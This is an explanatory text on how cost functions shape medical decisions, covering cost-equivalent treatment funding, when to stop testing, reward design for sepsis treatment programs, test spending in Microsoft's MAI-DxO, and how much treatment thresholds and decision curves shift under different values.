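Funding rules usually assume that patients want the most effective treatment. Some prefer a less effective one, for example because they want to avoid side effects or want a natural remedy. Wilkinson and Savulescu propose that a public health service should offer a reasonable but less effective treatment if it costs no more than the best one the service would provide. They argue that people reasonably value outcomes differently, that evidence about the best treatment is often uncertain, and that a patient's choice deserves respect when it takes no resources from others.

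They call this cost-equivalence and describe several versions. The simplest requires only that the substitute cost no more than the best treatment. A second also requires its cost per QALY to be no higher, while a third requires its cost per QALY to be within the health service's usual limit. Their example has four invented cancer drugs. The best, Cliximab, gains 1.5 QALYs for £20,000, or £13,333 per QALY. The table shows which of the other three a patient could choose instead.

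| Drug | Cost | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY | Costs no more | Cost per QALY no higher | Cost per QALY within the usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axemab | £10,000 | 1.0 | £10,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boximab | £10,000 | 0.5 | £20,000 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Daxamab | £10,000 | 0.02 | £500,000 | Yes | No | No |

Patients could also pay the difference. Someone who wanted Boximab under the second version would pay £3,333, which would bring the health service's cost down to £13,333 per QALY.

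Option B can be chosen under the proposal, but not under a price per QALY. If the health service would fund C, the first version lets a patient who prefers B have it instead, which saves the service £4,000. The second version does not allow this, because B costs £15,000 per QALY and C only £10,000. The third does, because £15,000 is within a limit of £25,000.

A fourth version applies when refusing treatment leads to expensive care later. Suppose the best treatment costs £1,000, but an untreated patient later needs £5,000 of care. If the service would pay for that care after a refusal, Wilkinson and Savulescu think it should also pay for a substitute that costs up to £5,000. All these comparisons have to include later costs, since a drug with a low price may cost more overall if it leads to more complications. They also have to include effects on other people, such as infections that a weaker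 vaccine fails to prevent.

One objection is that more choice could lead more people to want treatment. Wilkinson and Savulescu discuss two drugs for giving up smoking, varenicline at £163.80 a course and cytisine at £16.79. They imagine that offering cytisine raises the share of eligible smokers who take a drug from 25% to 30%. If all the extra smokers took cytisine and nobody switched from varenicline, the drug bill would rise by only about 2%. The objection matters more for a substitute like Daxamab, which costs as much as a good drug and does very little. The second and third versions exclude Daxamab.

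Doctors may also object to providing a treatment they consider unwise. Wilkinson and Savulescu answer that a doctor can advise against a treatment and still provide it, and that a patient denied a second-best treatment may choose none at all. They define a reasonable substitute as a treatment with reliable evidence on its effects and costs, some benefit over no treatment, and at least some doctors willing to prescribe it.

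The substitute has to replace the usual treatment, but this is hard to guarantee. A patient might give up the right to a blood transfusion in exchange for erythropoietin, then lose a lot of blood and change his mind. Wilkinson and Savulescu would still give him the transfusion, and either charge him for part of the erythropoietin or waive the charge out of compassion. If many patients changed their minds, the health service would have to add the cost of their transfusions to the price of the drug, and the drug might no longer qualify.

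## Cost functions for a series of tests and treatments

A clinician rarely makes just one decision about a patient. She may order a test, then another, start a treatment and see the patient again in a month. Each step changes what she knows, so the cost function has to cover the whole series. It also has to include the money, time and discomfort that the tests involve. Apart from any reassurance it brings, a test helps a patient only if it changes a later decision, so a scan doesn't help if the treatment would be the same whatever it showed.

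### When to stop testing

The clinician should order another test only if she expects it to reduce the cost of wrong decisions by more than the test costs. In the running example, leaving a sick patient untreated costs 1.5 QALYs, and treating a well patient costs 0.1 QALY.

Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 10% risk of the invented disease. Two tests are available. The first detects 80% of sick patients and the second 90%, and both correctly clear 90% of well patients. If their errors are independent, the results are:

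| Test results | Sick | Well | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First positive | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| First negative | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| Positive, then positive | 72 | 9 | 89% |
| Positive, then negative | 8 | 81 | 9.0% |
| Negative, then positive | 18 | 81 | 18.2% |
| Negative, then negative | 2 | 729 | 0.3% |

Without a test, the clinician treats everyone, because the 10% probability of disease is above the 6.25% threshold, and the 900 well patients lose 90 QALYs. With the first test, she treats only the patients who test positive. The 90 well patients among them lose 9 QALYs and the 20 sick patients the test misses lose 30, for a total of 39. The test saves 51 QALYs across the 1,000 patients, so it is worth ordering if it costs less than 0.051 QALY per patient.

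Suppose each patient who has the second test loses 0.02 QALY through discomfort and delay. Patients who were positive on the first test should not have the second, because even a negative result would leave their risk at 9.0% and the clinician would still treat them. For the 830 who were negative, the second test reduces the losses from 30 QALYs to 11.1. That saves 18.9 QALYs, while the discomfort and delay lose 16.6, so the test is just worthwhile. It would not be worthwhile if each patient lost 0.03 QALY.

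The general rule is

V(p) = min{ℓ(p), c + E[V(p′)]},

where ℓ(p) is the expected cost of wrong decisions if the clinician acts now, c is the cost of the next test and p′ is the risk after its result. V, the lowest achievable cost, appears on both sides because the clinician can test again after seeing the result. She therefore has to work backwards from the last test. Here, the option of a second test raises the value of the first from 0.051 to 0.053 QALY.

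Adding money changes who should have the second test. If treatment costs £6,000 and a QALY is valued at £25,000, the treatment threshold is 21.3%. A second test after a negative result is now useless, because a positive result would raise the risk only to 18.2%, still below the threshold. But after a positive result, a negative second test would lower the risk to 9.0% and spare the patient treatment. The second test is then worth about 0.10 QALY to each patient who tested positive on the first. If both tests tend to miss the same patients, for instance those with early disease, the second test is worth less than this.

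### Four datasets with different stopping points

*Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (Foo and Chang, 2026) applies this rule to four datasets of old patient records. It divides the information in each dataset into three stages and calculates the average cost of acting after each stage. An unnecessary treatment or escalation of care has a cost of 1. A missed case has a cost of 5 in the first three datasets and 10 in the intensive care dataset. The totals below include the cost of testing.

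| Data | Information at stages 1, 2 and 3 | Total cost at each stage | Best stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast lumps, 569 patients | Average cell measurements; their variability; the most abnormal values | 0.154, 0.152, 0.116 | 3 |
| Heart disease, 303 patients | Resting examination; exercise test; imaging and invasive tests | 0.486, 0.444, 0.476 | 2 |
| Diabetes, 768 women | Glucose, weight and age; pregnancies and family history; other measurements | 0.446, 0.447, 0.478 | 1 |
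| Deaths in intensive care, 2,359 admissions | Vital signs; laboratory tests; age, sex and other basic details | 0.918, 0.921, 0.846 | 3 |

In the heart data, imaging improved predictions too little to justify imaging everyone. It raised the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks sick patients above well ones, from 0.861 to 0.898. But it reduced the cost of wrong decisions by only 0.008, and Foo and Chang had set its added cost at 0.04, which makes one unnecessary treatment as bad as 25 rounds of imaging. Imaging everyone would be justified only if one unnecessary treatment were as bad as at least 125 rounds. Foo and Chang describe the test costs as illustrative, though they report that their main conclusions held under the other costs they tried.

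Their comparison also assumes that everyone stops at the same stage. Imaging changed the recommendation for 12% of the heart patients, so a doctor might do better by imaging only those close to the threshold. Foo and Chang acknowledge that their results are group averages, not rules for individual patients.

In the intensive care data, a doctor who looked only one step ahead would stop after the vital signs, because the laboratory tests cost slightly more than they save. Going on to the third stage is better than stopping at either of the first two. However, the risk estimates were poor. At the first two stages, the model flagged about 98% or more of the patients who survived, although only 8.6% of all patients died. Escalating nobody's care would have cost 0.86, which is less than acting at either of those stages and barely more than acting at the third. Correcting the inflated estimates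 might have helped as much as the extra information, which hospitals usually have at admission.

### A cost function for cancer follow-up

When patients return for years, the clinician also has to decide when to see them next. De Saporta, Thierry d'Argenlieu and colleagues (2024), in *Medical follow-up optimization*, wrote a cost function for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that nearly always comes back after treatment. At each visit, the doctor measures a marker in the blood, chooses one of two treatments or none, and schedules the next visit in 15, 30 or 60 days. The cost of the period up to that visit is

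C + κ(m − 1)r + βr (if treating while the marker is normal) + M (if the patient dies),

where m is the marker level at the next visit, 1 is its normal level and r is the number of days.

| Term | Value | How the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Visit, C | 1 | Arbitrarily |
| Raised marker, κ | 1/6 per unit per day | By simulation, so that waiting for another measurement can be better than treating when the marker is low |
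| Unnecessary treatment, β | 0.1 per day | So that 15, 30 or 60 days of it cost as much as 1.5, 3 or 6 visits |
| Death, M | 110 | So that a patient who relapses early would rather die than spend the whole period in treatment with frequent visits |

If the marker is at 3 after 30 days, the period costs 1 + 2 × 30/6 = 11. A month of unnecessary treatment costs 4, including the visit. The rates at which the marker rises and falls come mostly from the records of 748 patients in a French trial, but the researchers chose the four costs themselves.

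The death term is hard to interpret. The model assumes that a patient dies when the marker reaches 40, so the formula also adds a cost for a marker 39 units above normal. This brings the cost of the final period to 208.5 if it lasts 15 days and 501 if it lasts 60, although the patient loses the same life in both cases. If a visit is as bad as losing one day in full health, death is as bad as losing between 7 and 16 months. Follow-up costs also end at death, so dying early avoids the cost of later visits, which could number 160 over the whole period. A cost function based on QALYs would assign a higher cost to an early death because the patient loses more years.

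Treatment has no direct cost when the marker is raised, however severe its side effects. Counting all harm from treatment would require another term. There is also no term for money, though a hospital could include the price of an appointment in the visit cost.

De Saporta and colleagues adjusted the costs until the results for simulated patients seemed reasonable, with very few deaths and no more than a quarter of the time spent in treatment on average. This is a sensible way to find numbers that nobody can state directly, but it still requires an ethical judgement about which results are reasonable, and patients might judge differently. The method allows a doctor to change the costs for each patient, such as one who would accept a shorter life with less treatment, but de Saporta and colleagues call this "quite theoretical" because the costs are so hard to set.

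### Trading asthma outcomes against tests

Lakkaraju and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Cost-Effective Treatment Regimes Using Markov Decision Processes*, let a program find the treatment rules and the weights. The program looks for a short list of if-then rules with the highest value of

a × average outcome − b × average test cost − c × average treatment cost.

Lakkaraju and Rudin applied this to the records of about 60,000 asthma patients. A patient who went at least four months without an attack scored 100, and one who had an attack within two weeks scored 0, with two scores in between. They assigned costs to tests and treatments according to the physical, mental and financial inconvenience to patients. Asking about age or a cough cost 1 point, a peak flow test 2, spirometry (a fuller test of lung function) 4, and a methacholine test, in which the patient inhales a drug that can narrow the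 airways, 6. Quick-relief drugs cost 10 and longer-term controller drugs 15.

To find a, b and c, they set aside 5% of the data and searched for the weights that gave the best average outcome while keeping the average test cost to 4 or less and the average treatment cost to 12 or less, so the weights depend on these two spending limits. But the final rules had an average test cost of 13.87, far above the limit of 4. The published list could not have met that limit, because its first rule uses spirometry, asthma history and cough, which together cost 6 for every patient.

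| | Outcome | Test cost | Treatment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cost function | 74.4 | 13.9 | 11.8 |
| Without test costs | 78.3 | 18.3 | 12.0 |
| Without treatment costs | 77.4 | 14.0 | 12.9 |
| Without either | 79.4 | 18.3 | 12.9 |
| Doctors' actual decisions | 68.3 | – | 12.3 |

Comparing the rows gives rough exchange rates between outcomes and costs. Including test costs lost about 0.9 outcome points for each point saved on tests, and including treatment costs lost about 2.8 for each point saved on treatment. A patient might reasonably object to losing that much for a cheaper drug, and nobody chose the rate directly.

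The rules put cheap questions and useful tests first, so only 8% of patients needed the methacholine test. The rules also appear to give better outcomes than the doctors did, but the evidence for this is weak because a model had to predict what would have happened to patients if they had received the rules' choice of drug instead of the doctor's. Those predictions could be wrong if doctors gave controller drugs to sicker patients for reasons missing from the records.

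### Rewards for treating sepsis

In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions lead to the highest total reward over time. The program starts from the patient's current state, such as blood pressure and test results, and chooses an action. The patient's state then changes and the program receives a reward, which is a cost with the sign reversed. Its aim is to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

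where each r is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, makes later rewards count less. With γ at 0.99 and steps of four hours, a reward three days away counts for 83% of an immediate one. A program that learns to play a game can try bad moves, but trying bad treatments on patients would be unethical, so medical programs usually learn from past records.

Many of them address sepsis, in which an infection causes organ failure. Doctors must repeatedly choose doses of fluid and of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The simplest reward depends only on survival. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes a program by Komorowski and colleagues that gets +100 if the patient survives and −100 if not. This reward is hard to learn from because it comes only at the end of a long series of decisions. The reward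 also ignores the length of the stay and the cost of treatment.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Space*, added rewards every two hours:

−0.1 × SOFA − 1 × change in SOFA − 2 × tanh(change in lactate).

SOFA scores organ failure from 0 to 24. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, and tanh converts any change in its level to a value between −1 and 1. At the end, the program gets +25 if the patient survived intensive care and −25 if not. Wang and colleagues chose the three weights after trying several sets.

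Those weights determine how much survival counts relative to a change in SOFA score. A 4-point fall in SOFA adds 4 to the reward, and surviving instead of dying adds 50. If we ignore discounting and the smaller penalty for the score itself, the fall is worth as much as an 8-percentage-point better chance of survival. Without the other rewards, using ±100 instead of ±25 for survival and death would lead to the same decisions.

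Intermediate rewards can speed up learning without changing the best treatment, but only under a condition given by Riachi and colleagues. The extra reward must equal the discount factor γ times a score for the new state, minus the same score for the old state. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the last score minus the first, and treatment cannot affect this difference if every patient's final score is set to the same value. In Wang and colleagues' reward, the last SOFA score and the penalty at every step still count, so a lower SOFA score becomes a second goal alongside survival. Organ failure is partly counted twice, because it is also a major cause of death.

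Such rewards can mislead a program that learns from incomplete records. Riachi and colleagues describe a program with a similar reward, which recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. Its designers blamed the small number of severe cases. Another explanation, from Gottesman and colleagues, is that the program associated aggressive treatment with low rewards because severe cases in the records had both aggressive treatment and high SOFA scores. The program had no records of such patients going untreated.

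A program that also orders tests could have a different problem. If its reward falls when a blood test shows a worsening infection, it may learn not to order the test. The stopping rule avoids this problem because it is based on what happens to the patient rather than on what the records show. Under that rule, a bad test result is useful because it can lead to better treatment. Basing the program's reward on later health outcomes would remove much of its incentive to avoid tests.

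### Learning a reward from clinicians

Researchers can try to infer the weights from clinicians' decisions instead of choosing them. This method, inverse reinforcement learning, extends the earlier calculation of a cost ratio from a doctor's treatment threshold. It usually assumes that clinicians' decisions are close to the best available. Suppose doctors treat the invented disease only above a 20% risk because the drug is often out of stock. The method would produce a cost ratio of 4, when the doctors' real ratio might be 15, and a program using it would still restrict the drug after supplies recovered.

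Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, used what doctors wrote instead. A language model read the discharge summaries of intensive care patients with sepsis and scored each patient's course from 1, for a sudden death that might have been avoidable, to 5, for a good recovery. The researchers then compared pairs of patients and trained a reward function to give the better course a higher total. In the standard formula they started from, the probability that course i is better than course j is

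exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)),

where R is the total reward. A difference of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%. Pairs with a larger gap in scores, or with summaries that said more about sepsis, had more influence.

Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries. The language model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (a weighted κ of 0.910, against 0.917). The final data covered 25,370 stays. The learned reward correlated more strongly than a reward based on survival alone with days free of organ support (0.48 against 0.38), and somewhat less strongly with death (−0.57 against −0.64).

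The values in this reward come partly from the researchers' instructions to the language model. They direct it towards a score of 3, the lowest for survivors, if a patient leaves needing dialysis for the first time or has chosen hospice care. A patient who refuses further aggressive treatment may therefore count as a poor result, even if the doctors did what the patient wanted. The five-point scale also gives every step the same weight, so the gap between a prolonged death and survival with severe disability is one point, the same as the gap between a partial and a good recovery.

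Errors in the summaries can also distort the reward. Tan and colleagues warn of biases in how doctors document care and in how the language model interprets the summaries. They also had to leave out patients without a suitable summary. Doctors give more drugs to sicker patients, who have worse outcomes. A reward learned from those outcomes could penalise the drugs themselves, much as the earlier program associated aggressive treatment with low rewards. The learned reward did penalise higher doses for less sick patients, which could reflect real overtreatment, this bias or both.

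Tan and colleagues found that patients whose doctors acted more like the resulting program recovered faster and received fewer drugs. The finding about drugs is partly circular, because the program favours low doses for many patients, so doctors who depart from it will often give more. The results for recovery also appeared in a group of 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, though the effects were smaller. Tan and colleagues describe all these results as associations, not as proof that following the program would help.

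### Test spending in Microsoft's MAI-DxO

MAI-DxO is a Microsoft system that uses language models as a panel of simulated doctors to reach a diagnosis step by step. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports its results on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each case, the system chose which questions to ask and which tests to order. Each test added to the bill for the case, based on US hospital prices.

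TechRepublic's *Microsoft’s Medical AI Redefines Diagnostics* reports that Microsoft's system spent an average of $2,396 per case in one setting, compared with $2,963 for physicians. *Microsoft's new AI tool may be four times better at detecting disease* reports 80% accuracy with that 20% saving. The often-quoted accuracy of 85% is for a different setting, so it does not correspond to the lower cost. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that the 21 physicians, all generalists, could not use textbooks, search engines or colleagues.

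Microsoft published a further study in *Science* in October 2026 and announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). This time some physicians could use reference materials, and the study added more typical emergency cases.

| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, journal cases, physicians without references | 80%, or up to 85% | 20% |
| 2026, journal cases, physicians without references | 83% | 22% |
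| 2026, journal cases, physicians with references | 83% | 36% |
| 2026, emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

*의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, says that MAI-DxO weighs the expected value of each test against its cost. It cites Microsoft's estimate that diagnosis costs fell to a half or a third of those of existing systems. That saving applies to cheaper settings than the one that reached 83%. The report also cites TechCrunch's criticism that specialists or teams, not generalists, would normally handle the hardest cases.

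In the 2025 comparison, the system's cheaper setting was more accurate and less expensive than the physicians, but choosing between two settings requires an exchange rate between money and accuracy. If a more thorough setting cost $1,000 more per case and produced five more correct diagnoses per 100 cases, each additional diagnosis would cost $20,000. Whether that is worth paying depends on what the diagnosis changes: it could be good value for a curable infection and poor value for a disease with no treatment.

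A bill in dollars also leaves out how testing affects the patient. A painful biopsy and a harmless scan count the same if they have the same price, and a wrong diagnosis adds nothing to the bill even if it leads to harmful treatment. The journal cases cannot show how often the system would order needless tests for healthy people, because every patient in them had a condition to diagnose. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers could measure these harms directly.

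## How far the best treatment moves when the cost function changes

Extra weight on harm and a price on health both raise the treatment threshold for the invented disease. The table lists the thresholds and shows what each would mean for four patients. Treatment costs £6,000, and a QALY is worth £30,000 in the cost functions that include money.

| Cost function | Treatment threshold | 10% risk | 18% risk | 25% risk | 40% risk |
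|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health alone | 6.25% | Treat | Treat | Treat | Treat |
| Harm weight of 3 | 16.7% | Don't treat | Treat | Treat | Treat |
| Health and money | 18.8% | Don't treat | Don't treat | Treat | Treat |
| Harm weight of 3 and money | 27.8% | Don't treat | Don't treat | Don't treat | Treat |

Combining the two changes gives the last threshold. Treatment is worthwhile when 1.5p − 0.3(1 − p) is more than 0.2, the price of treatment in QALYs, so p has to be above 0.5/1.8, or about 27.8%. Together, the changes raise the threshold by 21.5 percentage points, slightly less than the sum of their separate effects (10.4 and 12.5).

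The choice of cost function changes the treatment decision only for patients with risks between 6.25% and 27.8%. A patient with a 40% risk gets treatment under all four cost functions, and a patient with a 5% risk gets it under none. If a clinic's patients have risks spread evenly from 0 to 100%, 21.5% of them fall in the range where the choice matters. If the risks are spread evenly from 0 to 40%, 54% do.

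### The loss from using the wrong threshold

The number of patients who change treatment does not show how much they lose. Treating a patient with risk p, instead of leaving that patient untreated, changes expected health by

pB − (1 − p)H = (B + H)(p − t),

where t is the correct threshold, H/(B + H). A patient exactly at the threshold loses nothing from the wrong choice, and the loss grows steadily with distance from it. In the running example, B + H is 1.6. If the correct threshold is 6.25% but the clinician uses 16.7%, a patient with a 7% risk goes untreated and loses 0.012 QALY. A patient with a 16% risk loses 0.156 QALY, 13 times as much.

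Suppose the clinician uses a threshold s when t is correct. Only patients with risks between s and t get the wrong treatment, so the average loss across all patients is

(B + H) × (share of patients between s and t) × (their average distance from t).

If risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and the error is d, the share of patients affected is d and the average distance is d/2. The loss is then (B + H)d²/2. For an error of 10 percentage points, the loss is 1.6 × 0.01/2, or 0.008 QALY per patient, about three days in full health. An error of 20 points makes the loss four times as large, 0.032 QALY. Small disagreements about a cost function therefore tend to matter little, because they affect only patients for whom treatment makes little difference on balance.

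A model that maximises accuracy uses a threshold of 50%, which is 43.75 percentage points too high if only health counts. This error loses 0.153 QALY per patient, 19 times as much as a 10-point error.

The loss is also larger if many patients have risks between the two thresholds. Suppose risks are spread evenly from 0 to 20%, which is more realistic for a disease that most patients turn out not to have. A clinician who uses a threshold of 16.25% instead of 6.25% then loses 0.04 QALY per patient. The best use of the treatment gains only 0.076 QALY per patient over treating nobody, so the same 10-point error now loses more than half the benefit.

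Many patients can also change treatment without losing much health. In the blood clot model of Mittman and colleagues, adding money reversed the recommendation for 70% of patients. None of these patients had a risk more than 0.7 points above the treatment threshold based on health alone, so each had little health at stake unless a clot is far worse than the treatment.

All these losses depend on which threshold is correct. A committee that gives harm a weight of 3 would say the clinician who uses 6.25% is the one making the mistake. Both sides can use the formula to calculate how much their disagreement matters, but not to decide who is right.

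### Net benefit and decision curves

To see how a prediction model or test would perform under different cost functions, researchers often calculate its net benefit. Among n patients,

net benefit = (true positives)/n − (false positives)/n × t/(1 − t).

If t is the treatment threshold, then t/(1 − t) is the harm of treating a well patient divided by the benefit of treating a sick one. At a threshold of 6.25%, this ratio is 1/15.

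The first test from the earlier example, given to 1,000 patients with a 10% risk, finds 80 of the 100 sick patients and wrongly flags 90 well ones. Its net benefit at the 6.25% treatment threshold is 0.080 − 0.090/15, or 0.074, which is as good as finding 74 sick patients with no false alarms. The net benefit is 0.040 for treating everyone and 0 for treating nobody. The test's advantage over treating everyone is 0.034. Multiplying this by the 1.5 QALYs that a sick patient gains from treatment gives 0.051 QALY, the same as in the earlier calculation.

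A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, usually with lines for treating everyone and treating nobody. Four points on the test's curve are enough to compare the cost functions. The last column gives the test's value per 1,000 patients under each cost function, compared with treating nobody and excluding the cost of the test itself.

| Cost function | Threshold | Net benefit of the test | Net benefit of treating everyone | Value of the test in QALYs |
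|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health alone | 6.25% | 0.074 | 0.040 | 111 |
| Harm weight of 3 | 16.7% | 0.062 | −0.080 | 93 |
| Health and money | 18.8% | 0.059 | −0.108 | 77 |
| Harm weight of 3 and money | 27.8% | 0.045 | −0.246 | 59 |

The test is the best of the three strategies in every row. *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a way to check this. A test is better than treating nobody if the share of sick patients among those it flags is above the threshold, and better than treating everyone if the share among those it does not flag is below the threshold. Here the shares are 47% and 2.4%, so the test is the best strategy at every threshold between them.

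The four cost functions therefore also lead to the same treatments after the test, although they differed on all 1,000 patients before it. A committee that cannot agree on a harm weight might do better to look for a good test than to keep arguing. But a test does not always remove the disagreement. If a model gives each patient a separate risk estimate, its decision curve can be above both lines at all four thresholds while some patients still have risks between those thresholds.

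Poor risk estimates can put a model's decision curve below the line for treating everyone or the line for treating nobody. Hoessly explains that a model that overestimates risk may flag so many low-risk patients that treating nobody would be better, while one that underestimates risk may leave so many high-risk patients untreated that treating everyone would be better. Hoessly also warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary if the threshold does not reflect the real harms and benefits of the treatment.

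### Comparing results across thresholds

Decision curves are easy to misread if you compare heights at different thresholds. From the second row of the table to the third, the net benefit hardly changes, but the value in QALYs falls by about a sixth. This is because net benefit counts each sick patient the test finds as 1 in every row, but once money counts, treating a sick patient is worth only 1.3 QALYs, since £6,000 is equivalent to 0.2 QALY.

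Cost curves, which come from computer science, plot the expected cost of a model's errors instead. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, compared decision curves with one kind of cost curve, the Brier curve. Its height at threshold t is

2 × [(1 − t) × (share of patients missed) + t × (share falsely flagged)].

For the first test at 6.25%, this is 2 × (0.9375 × 0.02 + 0.0625 × 0.09), or 0.049. Millard and colleagues proved that at any single threshold, the same model is better on both curves. As the threshold changes, a decision curve holds fixed the cost of missing a sick patient, while a Brier curve holds fixed the sum of that cost and the cost of treating a well patient.

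In the running example, neither assumption always holds. Adding a harm weight raises the cost of treating a well patient from 0.1 to 0.3 but leaves B at 1.5, as a decision curve assumes. Adding money to the health-only cost function lowers B to 1.3 and raises the cost of treating a well patient to 0.3, so their sum stays at 1.6, as a Brier curve assumes. If we make both changes, neither assumption holds.

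Millard and colleagues describe real cases where the choice matters, such as prostate cancer screening. A missed cancer may take fewer years of life from an older man than from a younger one, but a biopsy is more likely to harm him. Both costs change with age, so anyone averaging a model's performance across age groups has to work out those costs instead of accepting either curve's default.

Averaging over thresholds makes sense when nobody knows which one doctors will use. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Brier score, a standard measure of how close predicted probabilities are to outcomes, amounts to such an average, with equal weight on every threshold from 0 to 100%. Critics had objected that this includes thresholds no clinician would consider, so the paper derives a version that covers only a plausible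 range.

The range can change which strategy looks best. Suppose a hospital treats everyone who tests positive on the first test, whatever the threshold. If a false alarm costs t and a missed case costs 1 − t, the average costs per patient are:

| Thresholds included | Treat positives | Treat nobody | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100% | 0.055 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| 6.25% to 27.8% | 0.032 | 0.083 | 0.153 |

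Using the test is clearly better than treating nobody over the range that people actually disagree about, although treating nobody appears slightly better over the full range.

Few researchers who build such models use averages of this kind. Flores and colleagues had a language model review 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half the papers that evaluated yes-or-no predictions reported accuracy. At the third, a health conference, the most common measure was the AUC, which does not show whether a model's probabilities are right. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score.

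### When risks or values are only partly known

Manski points out that an error in an estimated risk affects the clinician's choice only if the estimate and the true risk are on opposite sides of the threshold. For the invented disease, on health alone, estimating a 90% risk when the true risk is 30% causes no loss, while estimating 5% when the true risk is 8% causes a loss of 0.028 QALY. Measures of average prediction error would penalize the first error far more.

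Sometimes the evidence gives only a range for a patient's risk of illness. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, discuss the choice between watching the patient and treating aggressively in that situation. One approach is minimax regret, as in the earlier choice with an unknown share of patients harmed.

Suppose a patient's risk is between 2% and 14%. The largest possible loss is 1.6 × (0.14 − 0.0625), or 0.124 QALY, if the clinician does not treat, and 1.6 × (0.0625 − 0.02), or 0.068 QALY, if the clinician does. Minimax regret therefore favours treatment. Because losses grow at the same rate on both sides of the threshold, the rule is to treat when the midpoint of the interval, here 8%, exceeds the threshold. Under the other three cost functions, the whole interval is below the threshold, so the clinician can leave the patient untreated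 without a more precise estimate of the risk.

A more cautious rule, called maximin, chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst case here is always a 14% risk, so the clinician would treat whenever the top of the interval was above the threshold, even if the rest was far below it.

The endpoints can strongly influence both rules, and some possible risks are more credible than others. Dominitz and Manski propose giving each possible risk a degree of membership between 0 and 1, and multiplying the loss at that risk by it. If the only possible risks are 2%, with a membership of 1, and 14%, with a membership of 0.4, the loss from not treating becomes 0.4 × 0.124, or 0.050. This is less than the loss of 0.068 from treating, so the clinician should not treat. Unlike probabilities, the degrees do not have to add up to 1. The clinician still has to choose them, and in this example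 the treatment depends on that choice.

Similar reasoning applies to models whose predictions are unreliable. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, consider a patient with a predicted risk of 4% when the correct threshold is 5%. If the model might be wrong, they suggest a lower threshold, because the benefit of treating a sick patient is 19 times the harm of treating a well one. This agrees with the midpoint rule when the possible error is large enough. If the prediction could be wrong by 3 points either way, the midpoint is still 4% and the patient should go untreated. If it could be wrong by 10 points, the true risk is between 0 and 14%, because it cannot be negative, so the midpoint is 7% and the patient should be treated.

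Values can also be uncertain. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) notes that credible assumptions usually leave a wide range of possible utilities, and that people's hypothetical choices may differ from their real ones. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) suggests that researchers who lack evidence about preferences can assume several different distributions and find the best policy for each. The table of four thresholds does this on a small scale, using cost functions instead of distributions.

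Minimax regret can also combine several values into one decision. Suppose a committee agrees that the harm weight is between 1 and 3. For a patient with a 10% risk, not treating would lose 0.06 QALY if the correct weight is 1, and treating would lose 0.12 weighted QALY if it is 3, so the committee should not treat. The two possible losses are equal at a risk of 11.8%, which is the threshold for a harm weight of 2, so for this range minimax regret is the same as using the midpoint weight. The method treats a QALY lost under one set of values as equal to a weighted QALY lost under another, which committee members might dispute.

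Accepting a small loss can also reduce the amount of evidence researchers need. Manski describes a melanoma trial that compared removing lymph nodes with monitoring them in 1,939 patients. Manski and Tetenov recalculated how many patients it needed, using a simple welfare measure that counted three-year survival as 1 and subtracted 0.2 for lymphoedema, a lasting swelling that surgery can cause. The trial's designers had accepted a 17% chance of missing a 5-percentage-point difference in survival, which implies a tolerable average loss of 0.0085. With that limit, 488 patients would have been enough. The calculation depends on the 0.2, which would be too low for a patient who minds lymphoedema much more.

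### Changing the reward for treating sepsis

For a single decision, researchers can calculate how a new cost function changes the threshold. When a program learns a long series of treatments from records, they usually have to retrain it to see how its choices change. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) did this in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, using the records of 7,956 intensive care patients with sepsis. Their program chose among five dose levels each of fluid and vasopressors during the first 72 hours of care.

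The standard version got a reward every hour for lowering the predicted chance of death within 30 days. Lu and colleagues compared it with versions that got a long-term reward, based on how long the patient lived and their organ failure score at the end of the stay. Only survival time mattered when a number C was set high, but at low C the final organ failure score also mattered a lot for patients who lived more than a year.

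The team also changed several technical choices that have nothing to do with values:

| Change | Effect on the program's recommendations |
|---|---|
| Long-term reward | High fluid doses more often at every value of C, with the maximum dose 40% of the time when C was 100 |
| No record of past treatment | Vasopressors at every step, and frequent high doses of both treatments |
| Decisions every four hours instead of every hour | Vasopressors 40% more often, and fluid alone 34% less often |
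| Different random starting point | Large differences in vasopressor use, with similar estimated results |

Changing the rewards clearly affected treatment, but the experiment cannot show how much of the change came from the values in the rewards. With long-term rewards, the program's recommendations also varied much more between random starting points. The team trained each version five times and kept the best run, but had to measure "best" differently for the long-term rewards. Some of the extra fluid may therefore come from unstable training.

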